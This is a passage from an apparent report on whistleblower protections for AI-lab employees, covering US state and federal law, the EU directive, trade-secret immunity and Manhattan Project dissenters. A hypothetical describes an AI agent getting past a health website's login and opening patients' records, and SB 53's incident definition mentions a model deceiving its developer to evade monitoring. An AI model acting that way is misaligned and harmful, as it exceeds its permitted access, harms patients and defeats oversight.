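The employer usually holds the evidence. Kim says that xAI took his laptop and cut off his access to its systems on the evening it fired him, which would have left him without his own messages. He can demand them in his lawsuit, but he had to write the complaint first. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* advises employees to keep records of what they reported and how their treatment changed. The advice is sound but risky to follow at an AI lab, where an employee who forwards her warnings to a personal account may set off the same alert as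 a thief and gives the company a lawful reason to dismiss her. A private note of dates, recipients and subjects, with no technical details, is much safer, though less persuasive to a jury than the messages.

Many employers require new staff to accept private arbitration, in which an arbitrator rather than a jury decides disputes behind closed doors. California passed a law against this requirement, but the Ninth Circuit blocked it in February 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that critics think arbitration favours employers and discourages claims, while business groups call it cheaper and more efficient for both sides. A cheap hearing may suit an employee who only wants lost pay, but the public learns nothing about the danger she reported, and the next employee cannot find out how her case ended.

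The engineers SpaceX dismissed had all signed arbitration agreements. On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that they could still keep their case in court, because a 2022 federal law overrides such agreements in sexual harassment disputes. According to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, the dissenting judge warned that workers could now escape arbitration by saying "the magic words". SpaceX denies the allegations, and more than four years after the dismissals no court has ruled on whether they are true.

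An engineer dismissed for warning about biological weapons could not use that exception. Kim filed his case in open court, and nobody has reported whether he signed an arbitration agreement. If he did, xAI could try to have the case moved to arbitration, and the public might never see the company's answer to his claims.

### But-for cause and contributing factor

When a dismissal has several causes, the result can depend on the standard of proof, which differs between laws. Under a "but-for" standard, the employee must prove that the company would not have dismissed her if she had made no disclosure. The disclosure need not be the only cause.

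Under a "contributing factor" standard, the employee only has to prove that the disclosure played a part in her dismissal. The employer then loses unless it can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Such evidence must make the claim highly probable, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test for ordinary civil claims.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) is the leading case on the contributing-factor standard. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's customers and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, eventually recommended removing him from his post, and UBS dismissed him. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded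 companies who report fraud on shareholders, and a jury found for him.

A federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been asked whether UBS acted with retaliatory intent (roughly, ill will). The Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to prove this. A company breaks the law if it treats an employee worse because of a protected report, even without ill will. For instance, it would not have helped UBS if it had dismissed Murray because it thought he would be happier in a less regulated job, JD Supra explains. The employee must still show that the report was a reason for the decision, as Justice Samuel Alito emphasised in a separate opinion quoted by Ogletree.

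In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a report contributes to a dismissal if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision, according to Employment Law Worldview. The appeals court reasoned that a report might tend to affect such decisions without having affected this one.

An invented case shows how much the two standards can differ. Tomas tests models at a lab. In March he tells the company's lawyers that its published safety results omit failed tests, which he reasonably believes is unlawful because it misleads customers. In May he emails a confidential planning document to his personal account to read over the weekend. The lab dismisses him in June, citing the email.

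Tomas sues, and the lab has to hand over its records. They include a message from his manager to the personnel department: "After that business with the lawyers, I'm not giving him a second chance." They also show that the lab had caught six other employees sending confidential files home, none of whom had reported anything. The lab dismissed four of them and warned two.

Tomas probably loses under the but-for standard. The message shows that his report counted against him, but he has to prove that he would probably have kept his job without it, and two-thirds of the people who did the same thing lost theirs. He probably wins under the contributing-factor standard, because the message shows that the report contributed to his dismissal. The lab must then prove it highly probable that it would have dismissed him anyway, which is difficult because it gave two of the six only a warning.

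| How the lab treated the six earlier employees | Likely result under but-for | Likely result under contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed all six | Tomas loses | Tomas loses |
| Dismissed four, warned two | Tomas loses | Tomas wins |
| Dismissed one, warned five | Tomas wins | Tomas wins |

Let *p* be the probability that the lab would have dismissed Tomas if he had reported nothing. Under the but-for standard, he wins if *p* is below 50%. Under the contributing-factor standard, once he has shown that the report played a part, he wins unless *p* is high enough to count as clear and convincing. Courts don't give that threshold a number, but if it is about 75%, the two standards give different results when *p* is between 50% and 75%. Jurors don't calculate like this, and six earlier cases are a small sample, but the choice of standard matters most when the evidence is fairly balanced.

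Missing records also have opposite effects under the two standards. Suppose the lab had kept no record of the six earlier cases. Under the but-for standard, this would weaken Tomas's case, because he has to prove what the lab would have done. Under the contributing-factor standard, he could still use the manager's message to meet the first step, and the lab would then have no evidence that it treats everyone alike. This is a strong argument for the contributing-factor standard, since the employer keeps the records.

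UBS and business groups argued that if employees did not have to prove retaliatory intent, innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The Supreme Court answered that an employer is not liable if it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. This helps a young company less if it has no similar past case to cite. An employee who expects to be dismissed might also make a report first to gain legal protection. A lab can reduce both problems by writing down its rules on leaks and applying them to everyone, which is also good security practice.

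Kim relies on California's main whistleblower statute, which uses the contributing-factor standard. His claim about equity therefore does not rule out his claim about safety, because xAI could have had both motives. Neither standard would help Aschenbrenner or Beiermeister unless they first showed that the law protected what they said.

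## What whistleblower law protects

An employee who can prove that her company fired her for reporting a concern will still lose her case if no law protected the report. Whistleblower laws differ on who may report, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what the employee can win if the company retaliates.

Suppose Nadia is an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco who maintains the software its agents use to browse the web. A customer had asked one agent to collect figures on hospital waiting times, and Nadia finds in a log that it got past the login page of a government health website and opened patients' records. The company shut the agent down the same day. Five weeks later, the company has told nobody outside, and Nadia's manager says only that the lawyers are looking at it.

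The delay is realistic. In 2026 OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### California's two statutes

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the general statute that Devin Kim is using against xAI, protects Nadia whatever her job is, if she reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. She keeps her protection even if she is wrong about the law, as long as her belief was reasonable.

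It may be hard to identify a law that the company broke, though. The federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authority, and nobody at the company meant the agent to do that. State laws on data breaches mostly place duties on the organisation that holds the data, which here is the government. The company's silence is unlawful only if some rule required it to report what happened.

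California created a rule of this type in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But the definition leaves out many incidents that would worry an engineer. The list in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Nadia's agent injured nobody, so the company's silence probably complied with SB 53, unless the agent also hid what it had done, for instance by deleting its browsing record.

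SB 53 also protects some staff who report a danger even when no rule has been broken. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, according to the text on FindLaw.

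A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and excludes a recruiter. Nadia could argue that maintaining the agents' browser includes managing their risks, but the company could answer that she just fixes software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition ambiguous and describes a tiered system in which every employee can report a violation of SB 53, but only covered employees can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. The protection for other employees must come from section 1102.5, because the new chapter mentions only covered employees.

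The restriction was added late, and early drafts protected employees and contractors much more generally, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the law, said at an event that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. The final version also cut the maximum fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

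The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight is one qualifying type of incident, and the agent did something close to that. But opening patients' records would not injure 50 people. Nadia might argue that an agent able to enter one health website could also enter a hospital's systems and alter prescriptions, and the company would call this speculation. Investors' financial losses wouldn't help her, because lost equity value does not count as property damage under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025).

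If Nadia is a covered employee, SB 53 protects her when she tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. If she wrote to it, she would have to rely on section 1102.5 and would again need to suspect a breach.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The standard is slightly easier to meet here, since employees need only a good-faith belief, according to the summary of the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee every month on its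 investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone accused in the report. The quarterly rule is probably the most useful part of the channel, because directors who have read about the health website cannot later claim that nobody told them. However, three months is a long time to leave the website's owner uninformed.

SB 53 bans company rules and contracts that prevent protected reports, and it requires employers to tell staff about their rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and make the company pay her legal fees. The contributing-factor standard applies, as it does under section 1102.5. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, expects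 agencies to treat retaliation as a serious obstruction of the law's purpose, which could expose a company to further penalties.

Nobody has tested that expectation. No court is known to have decided a case under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, and Kim could not use it because xAI dismissed him before it took effect. The attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on reports from covered employees, starting in 2027. These may be the first public sign of whether anyone uses the law.

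### New York and Illinois

Nadia would have a better case if she worked in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects more than reports of illegal conduct. It also protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Former employees and individual contractors can use it too. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York for this broader protection, though Illinois applies a similar test.

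Nadia would not need to predict 50 casualties. An agent that has already entered one system full of medical records is a specific danger, and a court could well find it substantial. Before going to a public agency, she must normally try in good faith to tell her employer, except in cases such as imminent danger. Her conversation with her manager probably meets that condition. If the company fired her, she could ask for her job back, lost pay and, if it had acted maliciously, punitive damages.

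New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on section 740 to protect staff and has no equivalent of SB 53's category of covered employees. But it will help staff indirectly by requiring developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Any employee will be able to report a missed deadline as a breach without having to argue about how dangerous the incident was.

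### The bill in Congress

No federal statute protects private-sector AI workers in general. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so Nadia would not have to show that her job involved safety.

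The bill would cover reports of an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The security provision might have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board, though not the document he sent to outside researchers.

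Under the bill, Nadia could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. She could also go to her supervisor or to someone else working for the company who she reasonably believes can deal with the problem.

Nadia would only need to reasonably believe that she was reporting a violation or vulnerability. Courts applying similar laws usually ask whether the employee really believed it and whether a person with the same training and information could have believed it. Nadia has a log of an actual intrusion, so she would meet this standard much more easily than an employee whose warning rests on a forecast.

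Her main difficulty would be the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because the company would answer that it shut the agent down within hours. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but argue in their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that the phrase would make an employee prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They note that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response and that no federal whistleblower law uses the expression, so courts could take years to settle its meaning. An employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, in its defence.

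This is a good reason to delete the phrase, but the double burden is lighter than it sounds. Because the bill protects reasonable belief, Nadia would only have to prove that a sensible engineer could think the response was inadequate. Five weeks without contacting the website's owner would probably be enough. The phrase would do more damage if the company had done something visible but useless, such as adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it not to break into websites.

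If the company punished her, she would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she could get her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. If she had earned $300,000 a year and won after two years without work, the doubled pay alone would be $1.2 million.

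Employees may miss the bill's first deadline. Before suing, they must file a complaint with the Labor Department, following the procedures of an aviation law that gives employees 90 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the time limit as six years, but in the bill's text the six years apply to the lawsuit. An employee who spent a year looking for a new job before seeing a lawyer might find she was already too late. Congress could fix this by writing a longer deadline for the complaint into the bill.

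Employees could not waive these rights in any contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. A case like Kim's would therefore stay in open court even if the employee had signed an arbitration agreement on her first day.

### What critics and employers would change

The ban on waivers would help Nadia after she had spoken, but not necessarily while she was deciding whether to speak. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want AI companies to face a rule like the SEC's ban on agreements that impede reports. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in the 2024 financial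 year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write these agreements despite the rule, but it lets a regulator act before anyone has risked a job by reporting.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that he welcomed a letter from 22 groups backing the bill. The bill's remedy for such agreements is narrower than the one these critics want.

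The bill also leaves out many people who test models from outside. An evaluation organisation often examines a lab's model before release under an unpaid partnership. Its researchers might see that the lab had published only the flattering results, but they are neither employees nor contractors of the lab. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports their proposal. The legislators who wrote the act complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings of it had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the act to cover subsidiaries.

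Whistleblower law also leaves a gap in protecting equity. Double back pay may be inadequate compensation for a researcher whose shares are worth ten times her salary, and courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the law would be enough to expressly define clawing back equity as retaliation. That sentence would also need to cover excluding employees from tender offers, as OpenAI once threatened to do.

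Gitau and colleagues would also forbid employers to use a person's immigration status against her. This matters in an industry that recruits worldwide. A foreign engineer on a common type of work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Even if she wins a lawsuit against her employer, the ruling might come three years later, when she is already living abroad.

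The proposed fines are much larger than the bill's remedies. A company that retaliated could pay up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, so a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk $200 million. A large lab could treat $1.2 million as a minor expense, so the bill needs a stronger deterrent. The proposal also includes prison terms of up to five years for managers, which seem harder to defend. The reasons for a dismissal are often mixed, and a manager afraid of prosecution might keep an employee who really was careless with confidential files.

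Another proposal would have courts presume retaliation, subject to rebuttal, if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report. Employers could reasonably object that an employee who knew an investigation had caught her copying files could gain an advantage by sending a report that afternoon. The contributing-factor standard already removes most of the difficulty of proving retaliation, because a dismissal soon after a report is evidence that the two are connected.

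The bill can also be criticized as too broad. It covers any employer in commerce, not just frontier developers, and any violation of federal law committed during the "use" of AI. Its definition of AI excludes ordinary products that contain AI, such as word processors, but a bank clerk who reported that her manager had used a machine-learning system to hide bad loans would still qualify for protection. She may deserve it, but Congress would be writing a general whistleblower law for much of the economy under the heading of AI safety, and businesses with no interest in frontier models would have a reason to oppose it.

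The hardest disagreement is over whether to protect disclosures to the public. The bill doesn't cover disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. A lab could fairly reply that it can't take back a method for making a pathogen once it has been published. An amendment could protect Nadia for revealing that an agent entered a health website and has told nobody, but exclude the technical details of how it got past the login page, which she would rarely need to warn patients.

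### Its chances after the election

Grassley has twice tried to bypass the usual procedure. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September, Legal 500 reports, he tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another bill. Grassley's bill was still pending in early November.

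Pending bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so without a vote in December their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The defence bill is the most likely route to a vote. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public argument over that bill in November was about chip exports to China.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which Bernie Sanders is expected to chair. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate, so a bill with Republican sponsors has an advantage. Sanders said that Congress was "way, way, way behind" on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The same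 report quotes a spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, promising comprehensive AI legislation. A comprehensive bill could carry the whistleblower rules into law, or delay them while senators argue about data centres.

President Trump may be the larger obstacle. In September he said the government already had adequate powers to regulate technology companies. This suggests he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Grassley could present his bill as an employment law that doesn't regulate how companies build models. The bill probably has a better chance in 2027 than it had in 2025, but an employee deciding now whether to report something can't rely on it.

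### Could Washington remove the state protections?

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some funds from states that have them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors from both parties objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said "an executive order can't block states". He was right that such an order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

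Congress could pre-empt state laws, replacing them with federal law. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, Reuters reported. In the House, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues' account of events in November.

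Section 1102.5 would probably survive either bill because it is ordinary employment law and does not mention AI. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at greater risk because it depends on a definition of catastrophic risk from AI models. Even if Congress left both statutes alone, it could weaken them by cancelling California's incident-reporting requirement, which would leave Nadia with one fewer kind of violation she could report.

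Grassley's bill would not fill that gap by itself, because it protects reports of federal violations but not state ones. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover violations of state AI law too. If Congress replaces the states' safety rules, it should at least exempt the states' whistleblower statutes by name and write federal duties clearly enough for an employee to recognise a breach.

### Europe's wider protection

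The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers more people than the American laws do, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, and colleagues who help someone make a report. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She may report inside the company or go straight to an authority, which must normally give her feedback within three months.

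The directive also protects her if she goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If her employer then punishes her, she has to show only that she made the report and suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove otherwise. This is more generous than the contributing-factor standard, under which an employee must first connect the report with the punishment.

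In November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can report anonymously and still receive questions and replies. Reports made in the first months were confidential, but the directive generally did not yet protect people for reports about the AI Act.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so Nadia again has to identify one. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An intrusion with no lasting damage may not count as serious under the act's definition, though exposing health records could breach European data-protection rules. Under a voluntary code of practice, these companies should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-week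 delay far exceeds that limit, which gives an employee a useful argument, although violating the code does not automatically violate the act.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Staff who work on AI for hiring or medical devices will therefore have fewer breaches to report until those duties apply. The duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models is separate from the high-risk duties.

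If Nadia worked in her company's Dublin office, European law might well give her the best protection, but it would do much less for her in San Francisco. The directive takes effect through each member state's national law, and an Irish or French court would have little power over an American company that dismissed an employee in California. She could still use the AI Office's tool, but her protection would come mostly from its secrecy.

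### What she may hand over

The laws on retaliation protect Nadia's job, but she also has to consider whether the log contains trade secrets. The fact that an agent opened patients' records is embarrassing but probably not a trade secret, because knowing it gives a competitor no commercial advantage. But the log might also show how the company's agents plan a task and recover from errors, which a competitor would like to know.

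The trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b) would let her give the log in confidence to a lawyer or an official if she suspects a violation of law. If she later sues for retaliation, she can also show the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, as long as she files it under seal. Employers must give notice of the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy document. An employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received this notice.

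The immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States, but not to foreign officials. If the health website belonged to Australia, the immunity would not cover sending the log to officials in Canberra, even though they would have the strongest reason to see it. It would not cover sending it to the AI Office in Brussels either. If the log contained a trade secret and Nadia knew that disclosing it would benefit a foreign government, she could even meet the definition of economic espionage. A prosecutor would be very unlikely to charge her for warning an ally about its own patients' records, but she would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion.

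Nadia can avoid most of this risk by taking the log to an American lawyer, who can advise her on how to warn the Australians without sharing it. Giving them the date and website address might be enough for them to search their own records, but even that could breach her confidentiality agreement, which the immunity does not override.

### Why a competitor cannot receive a protected report

Nadia might want to warn a competing lab if both companies use the same open-source browsing software and she suspects the flaw is there. The competitor's engineers could fix their own agents that evening, perhaps weeks before a regulator read her report.

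None of these laws would protect her for disclosing to a competitor. They protect disclosure to people who can investigate or stop wrongdoing, such as officials, lawyers and managers, and in Europe sometimes disclosure to the public. A competitor cannot demand the company's records or fine the company, owes it no duty of confidence, and can profit from what it learns. Section 1833(b) does not list competitors, and a judge would also doubt the purpose of a message to a company that might hire the sender.

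If lawmakers added competitors to the list, the person who sold a training method could include a safety concern with it and claim protection. In almost every trade-secret case between labs, courts would then have to decide whether the concern was sincere. The present rule avoids that, but it is somewhat slower. An official who receives Nadia's report can warn every lab at once, including ones she would not have thought of, and can leave out the parts that only a competitor would want. This works only if the official acts quickly.

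The table compares the laws and shows how Nadia would probably fare under each.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy | Nadia's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected breach of law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Job back, damages, legal fees | Good if she can point to a plausible breach |
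| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A court order against retaliation, legal fees | Doubtful, because of her job and the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A suspected breach, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body after trying the employer | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Fairly good, but only if she worked in New York |
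| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A federal violation, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people at the company who can act | Job back, double lost pay, damages, legal fees | Good, if Congress passes it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants and helpers | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | The company, an authority, or in some cases the public | Compensation under national law, with retaliation presumed | Good in Dublin if she can point to a breach, weak in San Francisco |
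| US trade-secret immunity, section 1833(b) | Employees and contractors | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation | A lawyer or an American official, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no job protection | Useful for the log if she suspects a violation |

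## Leaving, petitioning or passing secrets: the ethics of disclosure

An engineer who warns a competitor about a danger has no legal protection, but she may still be morally right. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat left the project, Leo Szilard petitioned the president, and Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs gave the design of a bomb to the Soviet Union. The comparison with AI labs is loose, since the project was a secret wartime military programme with no outside regulator. But historians know roughly how these choices turned out, which makes the choices useful for testing theories about what insiders owe their employers and everyone else.

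### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on the atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939 so that Britain could deter Hitler from using one. In an interview for the National Security Archive, he said this argument had quieted his conscience. He reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, early in 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, which removed his reason for being there. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

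When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore never heard his reasons. Rotblat learned from other conversations why they stayed. Most wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, others hoped the bomb would save American lives in Japan, and some feared for their careers.

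Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves worried that scientists might carry the project's secrets to other countries after the war, and the head of the British team could avoid a quarrel by removing members who weren't British. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. Conscience could still have made him ask to leave, while diplomacy made his superiors willing to let him go.

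The project finished the bomb without Rotblat, and he did not publish his reasons for leaving until 1985. His later work had more influence. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 (Holdren, *Retrospective*).

### Szilard petitions

Szilard had helped start the American programme by drafting the letter Albert Einstein sent to the president in 1939. By the spring of 1945 he wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. He and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) on 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. They argued that an atomic attack could not be justified unless the United States had published its peace terms in detail and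 Japan had refused to surrender. They also warned that the first country to use the bomb might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

An earlier draft of Szilard's petition was more absolute. He sent it to other laboratories with a covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. In the letter, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and wrote that scientists on the project would have much less excuse for keeping silent.

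President Truman never saw the petition. Groves had insisted that it go through official channels, then held it until August, when an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how others kept it from spreading. Military officers stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, saying it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Groves's rule that staff should know only what their own jobs required also meant that few people knew enough to sign.

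Groves later looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the Espionage Act, but found none. Less famous signers had less protection, and few continued in weapons work. Some could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted one. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with notes on its signers, found two official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. His inference is reasonable, though the lists include no statement of their purpose.

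Szilard did nearly everything a cautious adviser would recommend today. He kept the matter secret, used the chain of command and toned down his demands. His effort failed because the man whose plans he opposed controlled the channel. To avoid this problem, the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent recipient.

### Hall and Fuchs pass the design

Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he contacted the Soviets in 1944. He gave a written description of implosion, the method for setting off a plutonium bomb, to his old Harvard roommate, who took it to a Soviet officer in New York. In a 1997 statement, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He said he had expected only "a very limited contact"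 to tell the Soviets that the project existed.

The officer who received Hall's information recorded a different reason at the time. According to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, Hall told him that no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a terrible thing. Neither version is fully reliable, because the officer would have wanted to please Moscow, and by 1997 it sounded much better for Hall to say he had distrusted any monopoly than to say he had trusted Stalin.

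Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began passing information on the British bomb programme in 1941 and continued at Los Alamos. He believed that the Soviets, as allies, had a right to know about the bomb, according to *Klaus Fuchs* by MI5, the British security service. Dick White, who later headed MI5, thought his motives "relatively speaking pure" compared with those of spies who wanted money. In *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs (1950) said that he had at first meant only to tell the Soviets that the work was going on, but "they wished to have more details and I agreed to supply them." He called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb the worst thing he had done. After the war he tried to hold some information back, but he kept passing secrets until early 1949.

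Both men planned a small disclosure but made a very large one. Once someone has secretly given a foreign state one fact, the state can ask for more, and he can't easily consult a friend about whether to refuse. An engineer who means to send a competitor a single warning could find herself in the same position.

Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other. Gusterson (2023) estimates that their information sped up the Soviet bomb by about two years, so the test of August 1949 might otherwise have come in 1951. A British court sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years in prison, the maximum. According to The National Archives in London, his conviction rested solely on his confession. Hall denied everything when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The evidence against him came from decoded Soviet cables, which the American government did not want to reveal in court, and prosecutors never charged him.

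Oppenheimer, who had not spied, lost his security clearance in 1954 after opposing the hydrogen bomb. Gusterson concludes that the American security apparatus punished dissent more heavily than espionage. That was true of Oppenheimer and Hall but not always, since the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for their part in atomic spying.

Fuchs's colleagues also suffered for what he did. After his arrest, British security officers put several atomic scientists under surveillance. In the United States, officials had been trying to relax the secrecy rules on nuclear research, and Wellerstein counts the Fuchs case among the shocks that ended the attempt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) also reports that the case influenced Truman's 1950 order for an all-out hydrogen-bomb programme. Fuchs thought his espionage would put the two sides on equal terms, but it helped to speed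 up the next round of the arms race.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. A credible threat to leave also makes managers listen. But the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics.

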